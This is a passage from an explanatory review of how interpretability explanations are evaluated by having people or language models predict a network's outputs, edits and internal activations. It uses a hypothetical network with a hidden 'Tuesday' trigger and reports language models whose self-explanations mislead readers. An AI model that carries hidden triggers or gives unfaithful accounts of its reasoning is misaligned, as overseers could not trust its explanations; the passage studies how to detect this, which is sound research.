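- Leaves from two plant families that laypeople can hardly tell apart.
- Kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused.

For the two animal tasks, half the images were ones the network got wrong. Each participant did one task under one condition, which avoids the practice effects that Colin and colleagues criticize in Hase and Bansal's design. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's outputs and then predicted the outputs for seven new ones. They saw heatmaps only while studying, but could look back at the images they had studied during the test. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and another saw heatmaps unrelated to the network, in case any colorful overlay made people pay more attention.

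Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy with heatmaps by the accuracy without them and combine the three rounds into one "utility" score, where 1 means no benefit. Grad-CAM scored highest for huskies and wolves, at 1.34. In the last round, people who had studied its heatmaps predicted 84.1 percent of the outputs correctly, compared with 62.9 percent for those without heatmaps. The best methods scored 1.13 for the leaves, and no method significantly beat the baseline for the foxes. The irrelevant heatmaps scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 on the three tasks, so extra attention does not explain the benefits.

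Colin and colleagues measured a heatmap's faithfulness by removing the pixels it marked as most important and recording how far the network's score for its output fell. A larger fall indicates a more faithful heatmap. Faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps helped people. If anything, the more faithful heatmaps were slightly less useful. Faithfulness also did not explain why the heatmaps failed for the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that, as with the highlighted teeth in the earlier example, a viewer who sees a highlighted ear cannot tell which aspect of its shape matters.

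Faithfulness may still matter. There were only six methods per task, and their heatmaps also differed in other ways, such as level of detail. A faithful heatmap may have done badly because it was hard to read.

### Varying the correctness of an explanation

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by varying only how correct the explanation was. They showed 200 participants curves that rose and fell at random, each with an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B). A heatmap marked the added peak or valley. The random movement produced bumps of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to find the one that mattered. The heatmap did not show the curve's class, so they still had to work out the rule.

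One group saw heatmaps that marked exactly the right place. For the other groups, Baer and colleagues shifted the marked area sideways so that 85, 70 or 55 percent of it overlapped the right place. Participants practiced on 20 curves, with feedback after each, and then predicted the AI's classification of 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an average accuracy of 0.5.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right rule |
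|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70 or 55 percent correct than when they were 100 percent correct. The difference between 100 and 85 percent was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of ten points or more between 70 and 55 percent. Faithfulness therefore matters to people, but a substantial improvement in a computed faithfulness score may make no difference to them if the explanation is still poor.

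Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With fully correct heatmaps, some people scored high while others stayed near chance. In the 70 and 55 percent groups, nobody scored above .75. Less correct heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the output, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of 20 predictions right, but only 12 of these named the right rule. Nine described a wrong rule and two described none. Luck cannot explain these eleven people's scores, because someone who guesses has only about a 0.6 percent chance of scoring that high. They may have learned to associate a shape under the highlighted area with a class without forming a correct idea of the rule. Or they may have known the rule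 but been unable to put it into words, which is hard with abstract curves.

Self-ratings were again a poor guide to prediction accuracy. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 percent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI works. In the 70 and 55 percent groups, 40 and 37 percent still agreed, although their predictions were barely better than chance. Ratings correlated with accuracy mainly in the group with fully correct heatmaps, and even there the correlations were only between .28 and .43.

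Baer and colleagues simulated the AI by letting the added peak or valley determine the class, so there was no network with weights or activations to understand. The simulation let them control exactly how correct each heatmap was, but the study shows how people use heatmaps, not whether any interpretability tool conveys what happens inside a network. Every group saw a heatmap, so the study cannot show whether the least correct heatmaps were merely useless or drew people's attention away from the right place.

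### How people can predict without understanding

Balancing a test by model correctness does not always stop people from using what they know about the subject. It works if their errors are unrelated to the network's, but people and the network may both misjudge some reviews, such as sarcastic ones. Suppose a participant correctly judges 90 percent of the reviews that the network gets right, but only 60 percent of those it gets wrong. The participant's own judgments then match 90 percent of the network's correct outputs and 40 percent of its errors, for a score of 65 percent on a balanced test. This may partly explain why Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted about 70 percent of outputs in the forward test before seeing any explanations, though they had also learned from the 16 examples.

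Another solution is to choose a task that participants cannot do themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, where people are right only about 60 percent of the time. However, real users often know the subject, and need to. Chen and colleagues argue that people can use an explanation derived only from the network to predict what it will do, but not to judge whether it is right. A reader has to know what a complaint is to notice that the example network is wrong about one.

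Another problem is leakage, in which an explanation gives away the answer to a test item instead of conveying how the network works. For example, a participant who reads "the network liked the praise for the soup" can predict "positive" without learning anything that applies to another review. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a language model to test two collections of explanations written by people, and estimated that about 85 percent of the explanations leaked in one and about 97 percent in the other. They do not consider such explanations bad, since a good reason often reveals the conclusion it supports, but leakage makes a high test score hard to interpret.

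Hase and colleagues propose separating leaking items, where the explanation alone is enough to predict the output, from non-leaking ones. The experimenter calculates the improvement over the no-explanation baseline for each group, then averages the two results. If an explanation method improved accuracy by 40 points on 80 leaking items and not at all on 20 others, the ordinary score would be 32 points and the adjusted score would be 20. The adjustment reduces the reward for leaking but does not remove it, so looking at the two groups separately is still useful.

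Hiding the explanations during the test prevents leakage more reliably, but then participants have to remember what they learned. It also tests whether people can draw general lessons from several explanations, rather than whether an explanation clarifies one output. For instance, prototype explanations helped Hase and Bansal's participants only when they appeared next to the item. Leakage is also a problem when a language model takes the test in place of a person, and such models may not use the explanation at all, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

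Forward simulation also tends to miss rare behavior. If an experimenter picks 32 reviews at random to test people on the example network, there is only about a 28 percent chance that the network misclassifies at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 300 reviews. Balancing the test solves the problem only if the experimenter already knows which outputs are errors. If every review in the dataset that mentioned Tuesday were positive, the trigger would never cause an error, and people who knew about it would make the same predictions as people who did not.

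Finally, people can predict outputs without understanding the mechanism, as the earlier pair of networks with identical outputs showed. Pinto and Paquette (2024) point out in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that people can apply a network's rules perfectly and still not understand it. If the network is simple enough, participants may be able to predict its outputs from its parameters without knowing its purpose or what its inputs mean.

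Pinto and Paquette's own questionnaire illustrates this. It is about a network that detects when students game a learning program instead of trying to learn. Participants see a grid of colored squares representing five consecutive actions by a student, next to the patterns the network looks for, and say whether any pattern matches. They are told what the network is for, but somebody who ignored that description could still match the squares.

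### How to game the score

The simplest way to get a high score is to choose the test items. For the example network, the same explanation scores 1, 50 or 100 points depending on the share of test items that are network errors. All three scores are true, but a tool builder who reported only the last one would mislead readers. Reporting accuracy on errors and on correct outputs separately is more informative. Here, the explanation raises accuracy on errors from 0 to 100 percent and leaves accuracy on correct outputs at 100 percent. Readers can use these figures to calculate the score for any mixture of the two.

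In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people and language models predict a model's answers to altered versions of a question, with and without the model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations improved accuracy, but the size of the improvement depended strongly on how the question was altered. Hong and Roth regard the alterations that produce larger improvements as more informative tests. A tool builder could also pick the questions that make the tool look best, so experimenters should choose the questions before they see any results.

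The measured benefit of an explanation also depends on the comparison group. In the last round of Colin and colleagues' fox task, people who had studied heatmaps from a method called SmoothGrad correctly predicted 61.4 percent of the outputs, compared with 58.8 percent for people without heatmaps and 48.5 percent for people with irrelevant ones. SmoothGrad's advantage is therefore 2.6 points over no heatmaps and 12.9 points over irrelevant heatmaps. Reporting only the comparison with irrelevant heatmaps could make a heatmap with no significant benefit look useful.

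The risk that explanations will state the answer is particularly high when a developer trains a system to write explanations that make outputs easier to predict. Restating the output is the easiest way for such a system to succeed, so training will favor explanations that do this unless something discourages them, even if nobody intends to deceive. Hase and colleagues trained systems in this way and therefore penalized explanations that gave the output away.

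### Prediction as a minimal requirement

Baer and colleagues acknowledge that prediction is only one part of understanding, but defend it as a minimal requirement. They argue that if an explanation does not help people predict an AI's decisions even in a controlled setting, it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This is a reasonable defense of using the test to reject explanations, but it also implies that a good score does not prove understanding. It keeps the premise from the earlier three-premise argument that whoever understands the network can do the task, but drops the premise that nobody else can.

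Their results show the difference, if naming the right rule counts as a sign of understanding. Of the 51 participants with fully correct heatmaps, 27 percent named the rule. Two of the 28 who scored below .8 named it (7 percent), compared with 12 of the 23 who scored at least .8 (52 percent). A low score was therefore strong evidence that a person could not name the rule, but a high score gave little indication of whether they could.

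Predicting a model's outputs may not be necessary for every purpose. Arora and colleagues also asked participants to edit hotel reviews so that the model became less confident in its original output. Participants who had seen the linear model's word weights during training reduced its confidence by an average of 8.9 points in the test, compared with 5.9 points for those who had not, although the two groups were about equally bad at predicting its outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few of the words that matter without learning how all the words combine. An experimenter who required better predictions before testing edits would have rejected the word weights and missed what people had learned from them.

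## Predicting the output after the input is changed

In counterfactual simulation, people start from an input whose output they know and reason about a changed version of it. They either predict the output after the experimenter's edit or look for an edit that produces an output the experimenter has named. For example, Arora and colleagues' participants edited hotel reviews to lower a model's confidence.

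Both tasks seem to measure understanding more directly than forward simulation does. To say what an edit will do, a person needs to know what the original output depended on, which is what Woodward's what-if questions are about. An explanation of the original output also can't simply give away the answer, because the test is about a different input. But people can still take shortcuts, by repeating the original output if edits rarely change it, or by judging the edited input themselves if they know the subject.

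### Who picks the edits

Suppose the example network has labeled the complaint "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us" negative. One participant knows about the trigger word and another assumes that the network always judges sentiment correctly. Their predictions differ for only one of these four edits:

| Edit | Network's output | Prediction without knowing the trigger | Prediction knowing the trigger |
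|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "soup" with "stew" | negative | negative | negative |
| Replace "cold" with "superb" and "ignored" with "charmed" | positive | positive | positive |
| Add "on Thursday" | negative | negative | negative |
| Add "on Tuesday" | positive | negative | positive |

If a program makes each edit by replacing one word with a random word from a list of 10,000, a test with 1,000 edits has only about a 10 percent chance of inserting the trigger word, "Tuesday". Both participants will therefore probably get a perfect score. An experimenter who inserts "Tuesday" on purpose needs only one edit to identify the participant who doesn't know the rule.

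However, the experimenter has to know the rule to do this, and a strange edit can be a hint. A participant may suspect that the day of the week matters just because someone added one. Edits that add "on Thursday" guard against this, because a participant who only suspects that weekdays matter will predict the wrong output.

Participants who have to find an edit can take a different shortcut. A participant asked to make the output positive can rewrite the complaint as praise without knowing anything about the trigger. If the review has to remain a complaint, only adding "Tuesday" will reliably work. The experimenter therefore has to limit what participants may change, or at least record how much they changed.

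### Precision and generality

When somebody asked the language model GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, it answered yes and explained that people in Muslim-majority countries rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, use this example to show that an explanation can be sensible and factually correct and still mislead people about the model. They propose two measures, which they compute as follows:

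1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write follow-up questions that a reader of the explanation should be able to answer on the model's behalf.
3. A reader decides which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each follow-up question. Chen and colleagues drop the questions for which it implies none.
4. The model answers the remaining questions.
5. Precision is the share of these questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer.
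6. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions. It is high if the explanation lets people predict answers to many different questions.

In one possible test item, the example network has labeled the review "Cold soup on Tuesday" positive. According to a slightly wrong explanation, it did so because the review mentions a weekday.

| Edited review | Reader's prediction | Network's output | Match? |
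|---|---|---|---|
| Cold soup on Monday | positive | negative | no |
| Cold soup on Friday | positive | negative | no |
| Rude waiter on Tuesday | positive | positive | yes |
| Great cake on Tuesday | positive | positive | yes |
| Cold soup last night | cannot tell | negative | dropped |

The reader is right about two of the four remaining reviews, so precision is 50 percent. One similarity measure that Chen and colleagues use to calculate generality divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring words such as "on". The two soup reviews share two of four words (0.5), the two Tuesday reviews share one of five (0.2), and the other four pairs share none. The average similarity is 0.7 / 6, or about 0.12, so generality is about 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, which means the explanation covers varied cases.

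Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer. People recruited online made the predictions after passing a qualifying test. Precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5's explanations and between 81 and 84 percent for GPT-4's. Precision was similar whether a model wrote its explanation before or after its answer. In a second task, the models chose which of two replies to an online post people had preferred. GPT-4 made the predictions for this task instead of people, and precision was between 85 and 93 percent.

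The measure can detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. Precision is also distinct from how convincing an explanation is. Its correlation with people's ratings of plausibility was only about 0.02, although the correlation between raters was close to 0.4.

It is harder to say how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. The models answered about 76 percent of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If the follow-up questions were about as difficult, a reader who knew all the right answers and ignored the explanations would also have predicted about 76 percent of the models' answers. The average precision with explanations was 79.8 percent.

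### Gain over a baseline

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add the missing comparison. They have the same predictor answer each follow-up question with and without the explanation. In both conditions, the predictor sees the original question and the model's answer to it. The difference in accuracy is the gain, the same score as in forward simulation. They also calculate a normalized gain:

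normalized gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

The normalized gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation produced. If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the gain is 10 points and the normalized gain is 10/30, or 33 percent. If it rises from 90 to 95 percent, the gain is only 5 points, but the normalized gain is 5/10, or 50 percent.

Normalizing partly solves a problem with forward simulation, where a correct explanation of the example network's trigger scored 1, 50 or 100 points depending on how many of the test items were network errors. The explanation's normalized gain is 100 percent in all three cases, because it removes every prediction mistake. But when the baseline is already high, a few careless mistakes can reduce the normalized gain to almost nothing. Suppose a reader who knows about the trigger predicts all the network's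 errors but mispredicts 1 percent of its correct outputs. On all 1,000 reviews, accuracy rises only from 99 to 99.01 percent, a normalized gain of 1 percent. On a test with equal numbers of errors and correct outputs, it rises from 50 to 99.5 percent, a normalized gain of 99 percent.

Mayne and colleagues evaluated the explanations of 18 language models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned records from seven datasets into questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether a person earns more than $50,000. Most follow-up questions used another real record that differed from the original in at most two details. Five language models made the predictions, and no people took part.

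Every model's explanations improved the predictions on average, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points, with a normalized gain of between 11 and 37 percent. Predictors that did better without explanations gained less. GPT-5 mini went from 77.9 to 83.2 percent, while Qwen3-32B went from 65.0 to 76.9. Part of the improvement came from correcting a bias in the predictors. When the explained model's answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly expected a change in 39 percent of cases without the explanation and in 20 percent with it. Telling the predictor that small edits seldom matter might have had some of the same effect.

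Even an ideal explanation may not lead to a perfect score, because some models give different answers when asked the same question again. Mayne and colleagues estimate that this inconsistency limits the normalized gain for Qwen3-32B's explanations to 78 percent. The actual gain was 36 percent, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

Averages also hide explanations that mislead. Mayne and colleagues checked ten models for this and found that about 6 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve.

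### People predicting from a model's own explanation

Hong and Roth tested 28 student volunteers, most of whom often used language models. The volunteers saw a StrategyQA question and GPT-4's answer, predicted its answer to a follow-up question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They later repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The experiment used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups made in different ways.

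| How the follow-up question differs | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Replaces a word such as "all" with "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Adds a condition meant to reverse the answer | 36% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 writes a new question | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 writes a new question | 46% | 47% |
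| Llama 3.3 writes a new question | 58% | 58% |
| **All** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model. The evidence is weak, because a difference of two points across a few hundred answers could easily be due to chance. Practice may also have contributed, as in Hase and Bansal's study. Average confidence rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38. The explanations seem to have made people much surer of their predictions but not much more accurate.

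Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. For example, one original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the follow-up was whether they could if they were modified to meet the specifications for pins. GPT-4's explanation mentioned both the Oscars' shape and weight and their purpose as awards, so a reader could not tell which of these most influenced the model's answer.

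Language models that took the same test appeared to benefit far more from explanations than people did, but Hong and Roth scored the two groups differently. People had to answer every question, while the language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. When GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to the questions with an added condition, step-by-step explanations raised its accuracy from 53.0 to 71.6 percent. This gain came from answering more of the questions, 88.0 percent instead of 63.8 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell slightly, from 83.1 to 81.4 percent.

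### People looking for an edit

In *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 participants did both forward simulation and the task of finding an edit. They studied a small neural network that used six measurements to sort wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they are edible. One group saw weights, which they could multiply by the measurements before adding up the results. Another saw rules as a decision tree, and a third saw a mixture of both.

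Participants first predicted the network's output for 40 items and saw the right answer after each. For another 40 items, they moved a slider to change one measurement, trying to reverse the output. The explanation was on the screen for some items, while for others they had to rely on memory. These are the clearest differences between weights and rules:

| Task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output for wines, from memory | 72.3% | 63.9% |
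| Predicting the output for mushrooms, with the explanation on screen | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Finding an edit for wines | 43.6% | 26.8% |

For mushrooms, there was no significant difference between rules and weights in finding an edit, so neither format was better in general. Rules were also harder to remember. People who had them on the screen correctly predicted 74.8 percent of outputs for wines, compared with 63.9 percent from memory. People using weights did about equally well with the weights on the screen or from memory.

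Rawshan and colleagues conclude that finding an edit is harder than predicting an output, but the percentages alone cannot show this. On the prediction task, guessing is right 50 percent of the time, while the success rate of a random edit depends on the network and on how far people move the slider. The study also had no baseline group that never saw an explanation, since the people who worked from memory had already studied one.

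A low score may also result from an inaccurate explanation. The weights and rules came from separate, simpler models that imitated the network. Rawshan and colleagues chose items on which the imitation agreed with the network 90 percent of the time, but the two may still change their outputs at different points. Suppose a tree's threshold is 11 percent alcohol, but the network changes its output for a particular wine only at 11.5 percent. Someone who understands the tree and moves the slider to 11.1 percent will fail, while someone who carelessly moves it to 14 percent will succeed. Participants with rules did make smaller changes.

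Rawshan and colleagues had previously asked 24 students to think aloud while doing the tasks. Some students repeated an earlier edit whether or not it suited the new item. One reused "the previous strategy of increasing the alcohol value" of a wine. Using a computer model of such strategies, Rawshan and colleagues estimate that people with rules reused earlier edits on about 43 percent of the items. Although this figure is inferred from their answers rather than observed, it suggests that many attempts involved little reasoning about the network.

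### What these results show about internals

None of these explanations showed people the inside of a network. Rawshan and colleagues' weights and rules describe how outputs vary with inputs. A language model's explanation of itself is also output, and it can be plausible without being faithful to the model's internal process. Hong and Roth state that they do not claim the explanations are faithful in this sense.

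Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations draw on information available only to that model. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer to the original question. The substitutes worked almost as well, with a normalized gain of 28 to 33 percent, compared with 30 to 36 percent for the models' own explanations. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could supply.

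The remaining difference, between 1.7 and 4.3 points, was consistent across five model families. Mayne and colleagues interpret it as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. It could also arise if the same habits shape both a model's answers and the reasons it writes, without the model inspecting its own internals. Either way, a reader who benefits from the explanation learns about the model's behavior but not which components produce it.

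Experimenters could use the same procedure to test explanations that come from inside a network, such as feature labels or a circuit diagram. More accurate predictions would show that the diagram helped people learn something about how the network responds to new inputs, but not that they had the right idea of its structure. The network with one trigger unit and the one with fifty respond identically to every edited review, so telling them apart requires changing their internal activations.

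### Edits that test the wrong thing

The results also depend on how the edits are produced, as the range from 40 to 84 percent in Hong and Roth's study shows. Chen and colleagues generate follow-up questions from the explanation itself, which makes the questions relevant but leaves omissions untested. Suppose the example network labels "Lovely soup on Tuesday" positive and the explanation mentions only the praise for the soup. The follow-up questions will be about praise for the bread and the cake, and the reader will predict all the outputs correctly, so the test won't reveal that the explanation left out the trigger.

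Mayne and colleagues criticize earlier studies for changing only one thing at a time, which cannot show whether an explanation captures how several factors interact. They also object to edits that produce unrealistic inputs. When they applied an existing method to breast cancer records, some of the edited records described medically impossible patients. A model's response to such a record may have little to do with how it treats real patients, and a reader has no basis for predicting it.

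Using real records avoids impossible patients but can miss rare behavior. Only 20 of the example network's 1,000 reviews mention Tuesday, and if the trigger were a meaningless string of letters, no real review would contain it. Natural edits are better for testing how well people can predict a network's everyday behavior, but finding planted faults may require strange ones. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that a model's users and developers should decide which edits matter to them.

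Edits can also test whether the reader and the model have the same factual information. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader may understand that the model compares weights but still not know what weight the model uses for a dollar bill.

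Chen and colleagues tell readers to apply the explanation wherever it is relevant and fill any gaps with common sense. If a model claims that omnivores can use chopsticks, readers should predict that it will say pigs can use them. A model that does not regard pigs as omnivores could answer no without contradicting itself, but its explanation would still lose precision. Readers disagree about how far to extend an explanation. After reading that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys have a shorter average lifespan, some thought they could predict the model's answer about turtles and sharks, while others thought they couldn't because the explanation gave no lifespans for those animals.

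### Vague and narrow explanations

An explanation can achieve high precision by implying answers to only a few questions. Suppose there are ten follow-up questions. A specific explanation implies an answer to all ten, and eight are right, so its precision is 80 percent. A vague explanation, such as "the network considered the overall tone", implies answers to only the two most obvious questions. Both are right, and the other eight questions aren't counted, so its precision is 100 percent.

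Reporting the share of questions for which readers could make a prediction would expose this. In Chen and colleagues' StrategyQA experiment, that share was about 59 percent. Experimenters can also make readers answer all ten questions. If readers of the vague explanation guess on the remaining eight, they will get about four of those right and score about 60 percent overall, so the specific explanation scores higher. Counting unanswered questions as wrong also penalizes vagueness, but it can make willingness to guess look like better prediction, as GPT-4.1's results show.

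A narrow explanation makes definite predictions, but only for easy cases. "The network labels complaints about cold soup on Tuesday positive" is true and leads to correct predictions for "Cold soup on Tuesday night" and "Tuesday lunch: cold soup". Precision is 100 percent, although the reader has not learned that the soup is irrelevant. Generality is meant to detect this narrowness, and it does here. The two reviews share three of five words, so generality is only 0.4.

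But a measure that compares words can easily overstate how much the follow-ups vary. If they were "Cold soup on Tuesday" and "Tuesday: freezing broth", they would share only one of five words and generality would be 0.8, even though they describe the same case. Generality also does not measure whether the explanation is right. Chen and colleagues found practically no correlation between generality and precision, so readers who are given only one cannot infer the other. Any such weakness matters more if developers train models to write explanations that score higher, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

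Choosing a fixed set of edits before anyone has seen the explanations would prevent both tactics from making the test easier. For the example network, the set could include complaints and praise, each with "Tuesday", with "Thursday" and with no weekday. Readers of the narrow explanation would then have to predict the output for a complaint about a rude waiter on Tuesday, and the explanation wouldn't help them get it right.

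## Predicting when an internal component responds

Experimenters can test what people know about the inside of a network more directly by asking which inputs will activate a particular component. They then check the answers against the component's recorded activations instead of the network's outputs. Knowing the subject matter helps much less than it does in forward simulation, because participants can't work out from a picture alone how a channel in an image network should respond to it.

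### The two-choice task

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual version of this test for image networks. Participants look at images that strongly activate a component, then choose which of two new images activates it more, so guessing is right 50 percent of the time.

Suppose the component is a channel that responds to stripes. One trial goes like this:

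1. The experimenters run 50,000 photographs through the network. For each one, they average the channel's activation over all positions in the picture, then rank the photographs by this number.
2. On one side of the screen, the participant sees nine photographs from the top of the ranking, such as a zebra and a striped shirt. On the other side are nine from the bottom, such as a clear sky and a bowl of soup.
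3. Two more photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the ranking. One shows a deck chair with striped fabric and the other a snowy field.
4. The participant chooses the deck chair by clicking a number from 1 to 3 next to it, which also records their confidence.
5. The screen shows the right answer.

Participants don't need to name the pattern, such as "stripes", or know what a channel is. Borowski and colleagues told laypeople that the strongly activating pictures were a computer program's "favorite images".

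### Photographs and synthetic images

The experiments compared photographs with synthetic images generated to activate the component strongly. In theory, synthetic images should have an advantage because they can isolate what the component responds to. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a component that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most probably show birds, so a viewer cannot tell whether it responds to the feathers, the beaks or the sky, whereas a synthetic image could show feathers alone.

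Borowski and colleagues first tested ten people on 45 channels of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier. All ten were familiar with such networks, and each did 45 trials with photographs as examples, 45 with synthetic images and 45 with no examples. A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, who did 160 trials each on a total of 80 channels.

| Examples shown | Participants | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthetic images |
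|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One strongly activating | 23 | 73% | about 65% |

Without examples, accuracy was close to 50 percent, so participants could not succeed through general knowledge. Both kinds of example raised accuracy, but photographs raised it more.

The photographs had an advantage because the two images participants had to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network treats real images. This justifies the design, but the experiment then shows only that photographs are better for predicting which other photographs activate a channel. Synthetic images might still give a truer idea of what the channel computes.

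Experts did no better than laypeople, which suggests that knowing how networks work helps little with the task. When Borowski and colleagues looked at individual channels, they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and they could not explain how the participants had done it.

### No gain from scale

Zimmermann and colleagues used the task to test whether the components of larger and newer networks are easier to understand. They had reason to expect this, because a larger network has more components and so less need for polysemantic ones, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

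The researchers compared nine image networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million learned numbers, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. For most networks, they picked 84 components at random and recruited people online until 63 had passed attention checks. Each of the 63 did 40 scored trials, so 30 people saw each component. In total, the researchers collected over 130,000 responses about 767 components from more than 1,900 people, and 76,000 of these responses passed the checks.

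With photographs as examples, accuracy was about 80 percent for every network, though slightly lower for the most recent designs than for GoogLeNet. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network that Zimmermann and colleagues tested with both. Before the study, they had decided that a difference of ten percentage points would matter in practice and chosen the number of components accordingly, so the result is good evidence against a large benefit from scale, at least for single components. It is weaker evidence about features spread over many components.

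### A program that matches pictures

Paying people for these trials is expensive, so researchers have looked for a substitute. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) repeated the two-choice experiments with measures of image similarity in place of participants. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed the idea further. Their program calculates how similar each of the two test photographs is, on average, to the strongly activating examples, and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If the result is d₁ for the right photograph and d₂ for the wrong one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

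p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(d₁ − d₂)))

where α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The average of p over 20 trials is the component's score.

These scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on the same components. Each human score comes from only about 30 answers, so even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82. The program also selected the 42 untested components predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two networks, and 236 new participants did much better on the ones predicted to be easy.

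The program then scored more than 70 million components in 835 networks. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54. In one network, the average score was above chance before training. It rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training images and then declined, while the network's accuracy kept improving.

The program uses only information about which pictures activate a component, and it does well on the same components as people do, so people may also succeed by matching pictures. A good score may mean little, as the untrained network shows. Its components have random weights, but many apparently respond to color, so their top photographs look alike. A participant who notices this is right about the component, even though the component does not yet do anything useful.

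### Scoring a written label

A component of a language model responds to text, and researchers usually describe it with a written label. Steven Bills and colleagues proposed the standard way of scoring labels in 2023, originally for neurons. According to Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, and Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, the procedure has four steps:

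1. Researchers collect texts that activate the component.
2. A language model reads them and writes a label.
3. Another reader, usually also a language model, sees only the label and predicts how strongly the component will respond to each word of some other texts.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

In easier versions of the task, people judge only whether a text activates the component at all, or whether a highlighted word does. Their answers give two scores, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the texts they pick as activating that actually activate the component. Chen and colleagues use the same name for a different measure. Recall is the share of all activating texts that they pick.

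The trigger unit in the example network is active on 20 of the 1,000 reviews, ten positive and ten negative. One reader has the label "the trigger word" and knows the word is "Tuesday". Another has the label "positive reviews", which someone might write after noticing that the unit always produces a positive output.

| Label | Reviews expected to activate the unit | Of these, how many do | Precision | Recall |
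|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The trigger word" | 20 | 20 | 20/20 = 100% | 20/20 = 100% |
| "Positive reviews" | 500 | 10 | 10/500 = 2% | 10/20 = 50% |

The correlation for "positive reviews" is zero, because the unit is active on 2 percent of positive reviews and 2 percent of negative ones. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a reader who predicted that the unit would never respond would be correct on 980 of the 1,000 reviews.

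A low score can occur because the component responds to unrelated things, because the label describes it badly, or because the reader misapplied a good label. The score alone doesn't show which, so Paulo and Belrose want to test features without labels.

### Finding the odd text out

In Paulo and Belrose's test, the participant sees five short texts and has to pick the intruder, the only one that does not activate the feature. In the other four, the words that activate the feature are highlighted. The intruder has highlighted words too, but they are chosen at random. A participant who guesses is right 20 percent of the time.

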